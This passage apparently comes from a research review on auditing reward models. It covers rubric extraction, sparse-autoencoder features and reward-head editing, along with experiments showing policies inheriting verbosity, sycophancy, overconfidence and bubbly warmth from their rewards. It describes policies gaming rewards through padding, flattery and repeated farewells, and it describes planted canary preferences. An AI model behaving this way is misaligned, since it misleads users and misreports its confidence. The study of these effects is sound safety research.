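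*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. Given two responses and which one scored higher, the explainer describes behaviors that might account for the difference. A rewriter then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it. Further training with DPO makes the explainer more likely to produce explanations like those that pass.

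Across three open reward models, GPT-4o's explanations passed 35–38% of the time, and those from the trained explainers passed 38–48% of the time. About 25% would pass by chance if each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score and the two results were independent. Some failures come from the rewriting step, because removing a trait is hard. Even so, an auditor should not trust a plausible explanation of a reward until an edit confirms it.

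The method also groups explanations from many pairs into general preferences. For RM-Mistral-7B, these include friendly, validating conversation (warmth and flattery), padding (verbosity) and assertive wording (a lack of hedging). They also include plain answers with little unnecessary commentary, which seems to conflict with the preference for padding. The preferences may hold for different prompts, and without an average effect for each, nobody can tell which would dominate in training.

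### Turning a reward model into a rubric

OpenAI's method, Automated Rubric Grader Optimization (ARGO), produces a whole rubric instead of separate traits. Sodhi and colleagues look for a text that, when they give it to an AI judge, makes the judge choose as the reward model does:

$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y_1,y_2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

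Here *p* is the probability of choosing the first response, according to either the reward model or the judge with its rubric. KL is the same measure of difference as in the KL penalty. In the sourdough example, the reward model gives the warm answer a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.04 for a rubric that leads the judge to 60%, and 0.39 for one that leads it to 30%.

A language model, the writer, learns to write these rubrics by reinforcement learning. It drafts a batch, the judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs, and training makes the rubrics that agree best with the reward model more likely. The procedure then revises the writer's instructions based on what worked. Early rubrics for one reward model contained elaborate rules, such as capping a response's total score if it invented a citation. After about 600 steps, the writer had dropped most of these rules, and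 agreement on new pairs had improved.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two in-house reward models. One had learned from the choices of people resembling ordinary ChatGPT users, the other from those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The best rubrics describe two different personas:

| | Ordinary users | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Warm or confident, and affirms the user's feelings | Natural, without excessive validation |
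| User's premise | Accept it | Check it with one question if key context is missing |
| Missing knowledge | Guess if the user invites it | Give a short refusal instead of an invention |
| Refusals | Penalized when too cautious | Under 60 words, with little apology |
| Extra suggestions | Welcome when relevant | Brief, and after the main answer |
| Accuracy | Minor errors are tolerable in a concrete result | Central, including no false claims of having sent an email |

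The rubric for ordinary users is the closest any audit has come to finding that a production-style reward model rewards flattery. Sodhi and colleagues call the bias "mild sycophancy" and warn that training on it could repeat the problems of an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o, which a later section covers. However, the two groups saw different prompts and responses. If ordinary users asked for more emotional support, for instance, their rubric would mention warmth more often even if the two groups had identical tastes. Scoring the same pairs with both reward models would remove this confound.

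On new pairs from ordinary users, rubrics learned from the reward model's scores reached about 76% agreement, while those learned from the users' original choices reached about 64%. The OpenAI researchers think the reward model is easier to describe because it averages out noise in individual choices. But a reward model can also learn a bias consistently, so its rubric may be no closer to what users want. Since guessing would give 50%, a rubric with 76% agreement still leaves much of the reward model's behavior unexplained.

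The rubric as a whole predicts the reward model's choices, but nobody has shown that each line contributes. Warm answers in the data may also be more complete, so the rubric could mention warmth even if the reward model scores only completeness. The rubric could also leave out a trait that matters. If the judge already marks down moralizing without being told to, its choices can match those of a reward model that does the same, even when the rubric doesn't mention moralizing. Deleting one line at a time and measuring agreement again would test which lines matter. Scoring pairs of answers edited to differ only in a trait the rubric describes would test whether the reward model responds to that trait.

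The two reward models are closed, but ARGO needs only scores, so anyone could apply it to an open one. The researchers acknowledge that a single rubric is too coarse for a domain that mixes, for example, sales reports with legal documents. They also note that they did not train a policy on an edited rubric, so they could not say whether deleting an unwanted preference from it would remove the behavior.

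In a related test, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (*From Constitutions to Control*, 2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. Three open models each scored their own candidate responses on these criteria and also ranked the responses. The researchers then used linear regression to find the weights on the criteria that best reproduced each model's rankings. For Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy.

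The researchers then changed selected weights, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on those responses. They measured sycophancy as the gap between the model's ratings of the same text when the user said they liked it and when the user said they disliked it. A larger penalty on sycophancy narrowed this gap in all three models, even for kinds of text absent from training. Editing an explicit reward can therefore change a policy as intended. But these weights came from a written constitution and the models' own rankings. An ARGO rubric only approximates an existing reward model, so edits to it may be less reliable. Selecting from a fixed set of responses also applies less optimization pressure than reinforcement learning, so Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether a policy would exploit behaviors that the criteria omit.

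### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses a long list of numbers as a combination of a few features from a fixed set. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses one to describe how the two responses in a preference pair differ. A standard program turns each response into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and one response's numbers are subtracted from the other's. The autoencoder must reconstruct this difference from about 4 of its 32 features. Because it can use so few for each pair, a feature tends to represent one recognizable contrast, such as whether a response refuses.

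The features have no names at first. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description. Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard it unless its labels correlate with the feature. For each remaining feature, they fit

$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where *z*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j*, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts any number to a probability. The coefficient βⱼ then shows how the feature goes with winning at equal length. (It has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.)

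This analysis describes human choices, the usual training data of a reward model:

| Trait of the response | Dataset | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | −14 |
| Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | PRISM | −8 |
| A definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | Reddit | +10 |
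| Optimism without criticism | Community Alignment | +12 |
| Refusal | LMArena, a chatbot-comparison site | −31 |

The choice of dataset can reverse a preference. Jokes, for example, help a response on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Developers who mix such datasets may get a reward model that favors a style no single group of labelers preferred.

These correlations can mislead. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, though three quarters of the labelers placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. They add that a reward model can learn a correlation whatever its cause, so it might penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

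The study tested the step from data to reward model but did not go on to train a policy. LMArena users often chose harmful answers over refusals, and a reward model trained on those choices answered 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Reversing the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature raised this to 46.2% without hurting performance elsewhere. One could audit an existing reward model the same way by replacing the human choices with the model's reward differences and seeing which features predict them.

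Benchmarks contain such patterns too. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches text datasets for superficial clues, found that apologetic refusals in the safety part of RewardBench 2 were always the correct choice. A reward model that favors apologetic refusals would therefore score higher on the leaderboard that auditors use to choose which models to study, even though OpenAI's experts disliked long apologies.

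Researchers have also used sparse autoencoders to describe the internal activity of reward models instead of the text they score. Riggs and Brinkmann, in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), trained them on six layers of an open 7-billion-parameter model to find features that affect the reward. Zhang, Shi and colleagues, in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), found a feature for ethical considerations, such as privacy and respect, that was more active in responses people preferred. This feature may respond to ethics as a topic rather than to moral commentary, so it is only a starting point for studying such commentary.

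### Recall, false positives and cost

No study has run these methods on the same reward model, so the comparison has to rely on each one's own tests.

| Method | What it may miss | False positives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Traits that are rare in the samples, and any that the judge also likes | 7 of 17 finalists failed the last test | Calls to a strong judge, which limited the study to one family of reward models |
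| *RewardExplainer* | Traits that do not differ within the pairs it reads | More than half of single explanations fail | Training for each reward model, then one pass per pair |
| ARGO | Local preferences that a single rubric cannot express | Unknown, since no test covers individual lines | Up to 1,000 training steps with many judge calls in each |
| Movva and colleagues | Anything outside 32 features | Correlations without a causal test | About 48,000 short AI judgments per dataset to check descriptions |

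Wang and colleagues measured recall by planting preferences in a reward model, such as a preference for answers that open with "Sure". The language model could often propose the right trait even when heavy noise hid its effect. It did best when the sampled answers included a fair share with the trait and a fair share without it. Each condition had only ten trials, which covered just the proposal step. In a separate comparison with 320 candidates per search, five rounds of variation did better than proposing all the candidates at once, but the researchers ran each version only once.

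Movva and colleagues report that their features capture 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. They also compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model proposes principles directly from preference pairs. Of 50 features from each method, 43 of theirs predicted human choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed LMArena users' preference for unsafe answers, but it found broader principles, so the two methods may complement each other.

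All of these methods depend on variation among the responses they examine. If every sampled answer is equally warm, none of them can detect a reward for warmth, even a large one. An auditor interested in personas would therefore need to include responses from models with clearly different manners, then confirm any proposed trait with edited pairs. Sparse features could suggest some of these traits, although Wang and colleagues had little success with them in early experiments.

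## Training experiments in which the policy follows the reward model

Some researchers have measured both a reward model and the policies trained against it. In the strongest of these experiments, they trained the same starting policy twice, with the same prompts and settings, against two reward models that score a trait differently. If the resulting policies differ by more than repeated runs with the same reward model would, the difference between the reward models is the cause.

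### Editing the reward head

In September 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues ran such an experiment in *BiasReducer*. They needed two nearly identical reward models, so they made the second by editing the first.

A reward model turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, *h*. Its last layer, the *reward head*, multiplies each number by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant *b* to get the reward, *r* = *w* · *h* + *b*. BiasReducer changes only the weights *w*.

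To do this, it has to find out how *h* changes when a response has more of a trait. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on about 54,000 of Skywork's preference pairs. They reserved one feature each for length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Measurements such as word counts taught each feature what to track, and for every trait except hedging, rewritten responses taught it which direction meant "more". The researchers then calculated the direction *C* in which *h* moves as a feature gets stronger, and subtracted some or all of the part of *w* that points that way:

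$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

Suppose *h* has only two numbers, *w* is (3, 1), and making a response longer adds 1 to both numbers in *h*, so *C* is (1, 1). Lengthening a response then raises its score by 4. With λ = 1, the edit subtracts 2 from each weight, leaving (1, −1), and lengthening no longer affects the score. A smaller λ removes only part of the bonus, and a λ above 1 turns it into a penalty. For each trait, the researchers chose the λ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points. For a new set of responses, BiasReducer ranks the traits by their influence on the scores and combines up to four edits.

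The researchers first measured the edit's effect on the open reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They collected 1,000 pairs of responses from a chatbot-comparison site. In each pair, the user had chosen the shorter response, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The reward model agreed with the users on 20% of these pairs before the edit and 56% after.

They then trained two small policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO for 80 rounds against each version of the reward model. Within each comparison, the starting policy, prompts, KL penalty and schedule were the same. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the responses to 100 new prompts. It marked a response as verbose or sycophantic only if the request did not warrant the trait. It also rated quality from 1 to 10 and was instructed to ignore length and tone when doing so.

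| Policy | Reward model | Unnecessarily verbose | Sycophantic | Average words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 53% | 6% | 274 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 74% | 8% | 331 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 58% | 4% | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 66% | 6% | 301 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 70% | 11% | 318 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 55% | 3% | 291 | 4.01 |

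With 100 prompts, each percentage point is one response. The two versions of the reward model produced verbosity rates 16 points apart in Qwen3-4B and 15 points apart in Llama-3.2-3B. Each difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the effect on verbosity is probably real. The differences in sycophancy are four responses for Qwen3-4B and eight for Llama-3.2-3B. They have the same sign in both policies, but a few misjudged responses or a second training run could erase them.

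Only the reward head differed, so the edit caused any part of these differences that isn't due to chance. Because BiasReducer changed several traits together, the experiment can't show which part of the edit was responsible. Verbosity may have fallen because the edited reward model no longer rewarded length, or because it no longer rewarded elaborate formatting. Sycophancy may have fallen because the edit targeted it, or because shorter answers have less room for praise. Runs with one edit at a time would separate these explanations.

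The edited reward model might also have trained the policy less effectively overall, leaving it close to where it started. Qwen3-4B's verbosity figures fit that explanation, but its quality rose more under the edited reward model than under the original, and Llama-3.2-3B ended up less verbose than it began.

A best-of-N test, in which both versions of the reward model chose from the same candidates, gave similar results without any training. With 256 candidates per prompt, the original chose an unnecessarily verbose answer 65% of the time for Qwen3-4B and 74% for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 59% and 62% for the edited version. The reward model's preference for verbosity therefore affects choices among responses that these policies write, as well as between the edited pairs in an audit.

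### Earlier experiments on length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced much of the increase in answer length under RLHF to the reward model. Researchers had noticed the increase for years but mostly treated it as a side effect of PPO. The team trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three kinds of preference data: human judgments of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and AI-generated dialogues in which one response came from a prompt asking for unhelpful output (RLCD).

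The researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight. This correlation is close to the reward association that the covariance rule uses. It averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 in the three settings, and PPO lengthened the responses in all three.

The study sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after PPO within each group to measure how much of the gain came from length. For WebGPT, answers of similar length improved by only 0.02 points, out of a total gain of 0.82, so the policy had raised its score almost entirely by writing longer answers. Gains at similar length made up 27% of the total for RLCD and 53% for Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit.

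That analysis still compares one policy before and after training. The better evidence on cause comes from runs in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model and repeated PPO. They trained three alternatives:

- **Balanced:** They removed preference pairs until longer responses won no more often than shorter ones.
- **Mismatched pairs added:** They added pairs in which the losing response answered a different prompt.
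- **Hard pairs only:** They kept mainly the pairs on which an earlier reward model had been unsure.

Each cell gives the correlation between length and reward, followed by the average length in tokens after PPO:

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before PPO) | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Standard | 0.72, 230 | 0.55, 257 | 0.67, 94 |
| Balanced | −0.13, training failed | −0.09, 148 | 0.62, 82 |
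| Mismatched pairs added | 0.35, 139 | 0.37, 256 | 0.43, 112 |
| Hard pairs only | 0.67, 141 | 0.31, 244 | 0.57, 97 |

The sign of the correlation matches the direction of the change in all 11 completed runs. But ten of the correlations are positive, and a general tendency of PPO to lengthen answers would explain those ten runs equally well. The balanced Stack run is therefore the most informative. Its reward model slightly preferred shorter responses, and the policy's answers became shorter during training. AI judges preferred this policy's answers to those from standard PPO 57% of the time.

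The correlation poorly predicts how much the policy's answers change in length. For WebGPT, keeping only the hard pairs lowered the correlation slightly, from 0.72 to 0.67, but the policy's answers were 141 tokens long instead of 230. For RLCD, adding mismatched pairs lowered it from 0.67 to 0.43, yet the answers got longer. The alternative reward models also differed from the standard one in other ways. For instance, the balanced WebGPT model predicted human choices only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The experiment therefore supports a causal role for the reward model, but it isolates the effect of the model's preference for length less cleanly than editing the reward head could.

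In another test, the researchers removed the reward model and rewarded only how close an answer came to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting policy 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, almost the same as for standard PPO (58%, 58% and 63%). A developer who looked only at these win rates could have mistaken a change in style for better quality.

### Stated confidence

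Reward models also tend to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added different confidence scores, such as "Confidence: 9", to copies of the same answer. Reward models usually scored the more confident version higher, even when the answer was the worse one in a preference pair. The researchers then tested whether this bias makes policies overconfident.

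Some further training corrected the reward model. Each preference pair was turned into four responses by writing out both the chosen and the rejected answer twice, once with a high confidence score and once with a low one. The reward model learned to prefer the high-confidence version of chosen answers and the low-confidence version of rejected ones. Its choices between answers with no stated confidence hardly changed.

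The researchers trained policies based on Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) with PPO on 20,480 prompts. A quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the policy to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. One run used the original reward model, and another used the corrected one with the same prompts. The table gives the calibration error of the Llama policy when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

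| Questions | Before PPO | Original reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.861 | 0.895 | 0.839 |
| Common sense | 0.208 | 0.222 | 0.121 |
| Science | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.027 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.461 | 0.548 | 0.399 |

The corrected reward model led to lower error on all six question sets for both the Llama and Mistral policies. Accuracy was about the same, so the improvement came from the policies' stated confidence.

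The figures also imply that the Llama policy trained against the original reward model followed it so far as to claim full confidence in every mathematics answer. The policy was right 10.46% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.8954, which add up to exactly 1, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. With the corrected reward model, the policy mostly learned to claim less confidence overall on the common-sense questions. Its stated confidence there averaged at most 89%, but was still a weak guide to which answers were right, and a slightly weaker one than before PPO.

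A third run used the original reward model but never asked for a confidence rating during training. The Llama policy's calibration improved on four of the six question sets, although Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO of this kind as harmful to calibration. When the prompts did ask for a rating, its calibration worsened on five of the six. One explanation is that the reward model's preference has little effect on training when the policy seldom states its confidence. The Mistral results fit this explanation less well, because that policy's calibration worsened on five of the six sets whether or not the prompts asked for a rating.

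These runs are strong evidence that a reward model's preference can determine how confident a policy claims to be. But they concern a confidence score at the end of an answer, and a policy that stops writing "Confidence: 10" may still state its claims without hedging.

### Following 101 features of style

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tracked many traits through one training run. The three Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemma-4 4B to argue about moral dilemmas. They drew 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*, and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The policy argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism.

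The policy judged its own answers, with no separate reward model. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, then compared every pair for quality of argument. It judged each pair in both orders, and the pair counted as a tie if the verdict depended on the order. An answer's reward was based on its record in these comparisons, minus a penalty for being longer than the other answers to the same prompt.

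The researchers tracked 101 features of layout, grammar and wording. For each feature, they measured how strongly it was associated with reward among the eight answers to each prompt, and how much it changed between the policy's first and second passes through the dilemmas. Across the features, the two measures had a correlation of 0.61.

A narrower comparison used the 58 features that changed in the same direction in this run and in two variants of it. Half of them had a statistically significant association with reward, and 82% of those (about 24 of 29) moved in the rewarded direction. If the reward had no influence, one would expect about half to do so. The 82% excludes the other 29 features, which had no clear link to reward.

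The reward favored "must", "should" and similar words more than any other feature of wording, and their use rose by about one standard deviation during training. Only a quarter of that rise remained after accounting for longer answers. "Because" and "although" became rarer.

The policy also became more direct on prompts outside the training material. On 1,391 posts from people seeking everyday advice, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2% by the policy's own scoring. It fell from 11.2% to 0.6% when the same replies were scored by a larger Gemma model that had not taken part in training. The formula for the ideal policy does not account for this kind of spillover between prompts.

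These results are the closest recent training evidence on hedging, but they are mixed. The policy gave more direct advice, but it also used "can", "may" and "might" more often, except in answers from a Kantian standpoint. Putting four example replies in the prompt, without any training, reduced indirect advice even further, to 0.1%, so directness can easily have causes other than reward.

Training hardly changed the policy's sycophancy. The researchers showed the policy each post and a version told from the other side, and counted how often it agreed with the narrator both times. The rate was 45.3% before training and 44.0% after. The training dilemmas came from novels and had no user to side with, which probably explains why the rate changed so little.

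Bullet points and phrases that echoed the "scholar of moral philosophy" role in the prompt spread even though the reward slightly disfavored them. Answers grew from 780 to 1,078 words, although the length penalty had canceled the judge's preference for long answers. The penalty compared each answer only with others in its group, so it couldn't stop them all from growing together. Some of the growth probably came with the rewarded wording, which tended to appear in longer answers.

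The reasoning that the policy wrote before answering shrank from 392 to 265 words, even though longer reasoning went with higher reward. The researchers had blocked training from adjusting that text directly. In a variant without the block, the reasoning grew by 47%. A reward association therefore helps to predict a change only if training can directly adjust the text that contains the trait.

The correlation of 0.61 is between reward associations measured on answers written during training and changes over the same period, so it is not a forecast. Such a match is expected under the covariance rule. To forecast the changes from an open reward model, an auditor would have to score the reference policy's responses before training, write down the predicted changes, and then train against the same reward model, kept fixed.

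Here the judge was the policy itself, so it changed with every update. On a separate set of human-written arguments, the share of pairs on which it gave no consistent verdict rose from 33.5% to 47.3% during training. Because the judge and the writer share parameters, a growing preference for "must" could affect both. A variant with AI-written dilemmas reproduced most of the changes in style, which makes the novels an unlikely cause. But no run used a different reward or a fixed judge, and the researchers ran each version only once. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the reward and the style changed together, but weaker evidence that this judge's preferences caused the change in style.

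### Warmth

The most direct experiment on warmth took place in a commercial product, Meta's chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart emoji. Users gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand, often at the end of a friendly conversation.

The researchers then trained three versions of a policy based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. All three used the same reward models for helpfulness and safety. The heart model had a weight of 0 in the first version, 0.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

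Hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3. The most visible change the researchers saw in the responses was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. Average length barely changed, so longer answers do not explain the increase. When the policy optimized too strongly for hearts, it began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which suggests that the reward model had learned that hearts often come at the end of a conversation.

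The three versions differed only in the weight on the heart model, and hearts increased with that weight, which is strong evidence that the reward changed how users responded. The evidence on warmth is less precise, because Han and colleagues judged the tone by reading examples and did not report a rate of warm responses. The heart model also came with its own prompts from real conversations, which may have contributed to the new tone. Because Meta built the model from private user data, the result does not show that any open reward model would make a policy warmer.

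*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with a reward for empathy, along with terms for length and response quality. The policies became more empathetic, but they also recalled facts less well and contradicted their own beliefs more often. This shows that a policy can learn warmth from a reward designed to teach it, but not whether reward models trained on general preferences teach warmth unintentionally.

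A policy can also learn warmth without any reward model. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 1,600 conversations rewritten in a warm tone, and the models became less accurate and more sycophantic. Shi and colleagues repeated this with 15,870 conversations and added a control, fine-tuning the same models on the original replies. A judge scored the empathy of each model's answers to counseling questions:

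| Model | Before fine-tuning | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

The control changes the interpretation of both effects. For Qwen3-8B, the warm replies scored almost a full point above the neutral ones, although a before-and-after comparison would show almost no effect. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on the original replies cut math accuracy from 39% to 25%, while the warm version reached 41%. Some of the damage that appears to come from warmth in a before-and-after comparison therefore came from the conversations themselves.

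## Training experiments in which the two come apart

A policy can acquire much less of a trait than its reward model favors. It can also acquire a trait that the reward model penalizes, or one that does not affect the score at all. The experiments below reveal five ways in which the link fails:

| Cause | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening | Favors a trait | Barely acquires it |
| Correlated quality | Penalizes a trait | Shows it more often |
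| Starting point | Is the same for several policies | Each keeps much of its own manner |
| Mismatch | Ranks responses well | Learns little |
| Learning from text | Gives a trait no reward | Acquires it anyway |

### Weakening

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a preference in reward models and measured how much of it reached the policies. The Google researchers wanted to help outsiders find out whether a company trains its chatbot on users' private documents. An auditor would put a marker in documents and give good ratings to answers that contain a canary, an odd string such as a row of emojis or meaningless capital letters. If the company trained on those documents and ratings, the chatbot should become more likely to write the canary when the marker appears.

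The researchers simulated this with small policies (1.5 to 2 billion parameters) on two tasks, answering questions about documents and summarizing meetings. About 1% of the training examples had the marker. Simulated raters normally approved about 60% of decent answers. With the marker present, they approved about 70% of decent answers with the canary and 50% of those without it.

| Effect of adding the marker | Questions | Meetings |
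|---|---|---|
| Change in the reward for an answer with the canary | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Change in the policy's log-probability of writing the canary | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Chen and colleagues divide the second row by the first and conclude that 17–23% of the signal reached the policy. But the two rows use different scales, so the ratio doesn't measure how much of the signal reached the policy. These reward models predict approval, so a reward gap of 0.48 means the odds of approval are about 1.6 times as high. A log-probability gap of 0.08 means the policy is about 8% more likely to write the canary. Multiplying every reward and β by ten would leave the ideal policy unchanged but reduce the ratio from 17% to 1.7%.

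The reward gap also compares the same answer with and without the marker in the prompt, and reward differences between prompts do not affect training. Chen and colleagues balanced the average ratings of marked and unmarked examples, so the marker probably did not raise the scores of all answers equally. Even so, the relevant comparison is between two answers to the same marked document, one with the canary and one without.

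Converting the reward gap into odds suggests that the weakening was far greater than 17–23%. Chen and colleagues set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.04 for GRPO and 0.01 for PPO. If two answers to the same prompt differed in reward by 0.48, ideal training at β = 0.04 would multiply the odds of the canary by *e*^12, or about 163,000. They attribute the weakening to the KL penalty, but a penalty this small would have allowed a much larger change.

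A more likely cause is that the policies had too few chances to learn the behavior, since training made only one pass through the data and few examples had the marker. The researchers even added an instruction to the query to write the canary, so that the policies would produce some canaries that training could reward. When they lowered the share of marked examples to 0.1%, the effect on the policy approached zero.

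The effect also varied between runs. For each task, the researchers trained 50 policies with the marked documents and 50 without any documents. On the question task, a test that wrongly flagged 10% of the policies trained without documents flagged 67% of those trained with them. A much stricter threshold flagged about as many, so some policies had clearly picked up the preference while the rest showed no sign of it. The runs differed in their documents and random seeds. If a trait fails to spread in a single training run, that is therefore weak evidence that the reward model has no influence on the trait.

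Weakening is probably milder for persona traits. Almost any response can be warm or long-winded, so training can reinforce these traits on nearly every prompt. An auditor can check this by counting how many responses show the trait during training and by testing intermediate checkpoints. If the trait is still becoming more common when training ends, measuring only the final policy will underestimate the reward model's influence.

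### Correlated quality

In the bullet-point example, a trait lowered the reward of every response that had it but still spread, because it occurred mostly in correct answers. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) found this pattern in four open reward models. The policy it studied tended to mention "AI" in its better answers, whether or not the topic called for it. None of the four reward models had been trained on this policy's responses.

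The researchers first had GPT-4.1-mini write two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, similar in content except that one frequently mentioned "AI". They then scored the policy's own responses:

| Reward model | Matched pairs in which the "AI" version scored higher | Average reward in matched pairs, with and without "AI" | Average reward of the policy's own responses, with and without "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
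| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 24.2% | 3.18, 7.70 | −6.34, −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.07, −0.04 | −0.10, −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 8.96, 10.53 | 6.43, −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.75, 3.11 | 2.44, 1.42 |

All four reward models penalized the word "AI" in matched pairs but gave the policy's own responses higher rewards when they contained it. The averages in the last column pool different prompts, so the difference could come from the prompts rather than the word. Best-of-N selection avoids this problem because it compares only answers to the same prompt, and there too the reward models selected answers with "AI" more often as N grew.

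A control supports the explanation that the answers with "AI" won because they were better in other ways. When Hahm and colleagues used a policy whose answers were about equally good with and without "AI", best-of-N selection did not make the word more common. The control used a new reward model rather than the four in the table, so it tests the explanation in general but not for the scores in the table.

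The researchers used the four reward models only to select responses. By the covariance rule, training a language model with them should also make the word more common, at least at first.

The same could happen with a persona. If a policy's warm answers are also its most complete ones, a reward model that slightly penalizes warmth can still make the policy warmer. To detect this, an auditor can score the policy's own responses, then edit the trait out of those that have it and score them again. If responses with the trait have higher rewards on average, but removing the trait raises the reward, something else in those responses is raising their reward. The auditor may be able to identify it by grading the responses for accuracy and completeness, then comparing only those with equal grades. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that the same reward can change a trait differently in policies that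 combine traits differently, so the auditor has to repeat the test for each policy.

### Starting point

Two language models trained against the same reward model can still have different manners. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao et al., 2025) tested this with a psychological model of politeness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The prompt gives the expert's real opinion as a rating from one to five stars, and the language model chooses among eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing".

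The psychological model assumes that a speaker chooses reply *u*, given true opinion *s*, with probability

$$P(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}\,]\big)$$

*U*_inf is high if a listener could work out the speaker's true opinion from the reply, and *U*_soc is high if the reply suggests a flattering opinion. *U*_pre is high if the speaker comes across as having the intended balance of honesty and kindness, φ, which runs from 0 (all kindness) to 1 (all honesty). The weights ω measure how much each goal matters to the speaker, and α measures how consistently the speaker pursues them. The researchers estimated all these numbers from each language model's choices.

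The experiments started from two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each was fine-tuned on the chosen responses from one of two preference datasets, UltraFeedback or Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and then trained with either DPO or PPO, which gave eight combinations of model, dataset and method. All four PPO runs used the same open reward model, ArmoRM.

The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training, but the two model families did not converge. With either dataset and either algorithm, Qwen put more weight than the other family on informing the listener and less on how the speaker came across. Models trained on HH-RLHF put more weight on the listener's feelings than those trained on the other dataset, even under PPO. ArmoRM scored all the PPO runs, so that difference must have come from something other than the reward model, most likely the fine-tuning examples.

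One result does suggest that the shared reward model had an influence. Under PPO, φ moved to about 0.7 in all four runs, whereas under DPO, Qwen ended near 1 and Llama lower. ArmoRM may have moved the policies toward the same outward balance of honesty and kindness while leaving other differences in place. However, these results come from multiple-choice answers about a speaker's remarks, and a policy might be more or less tactful when it writes its own reply.

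#### Opinions after fine-tuning

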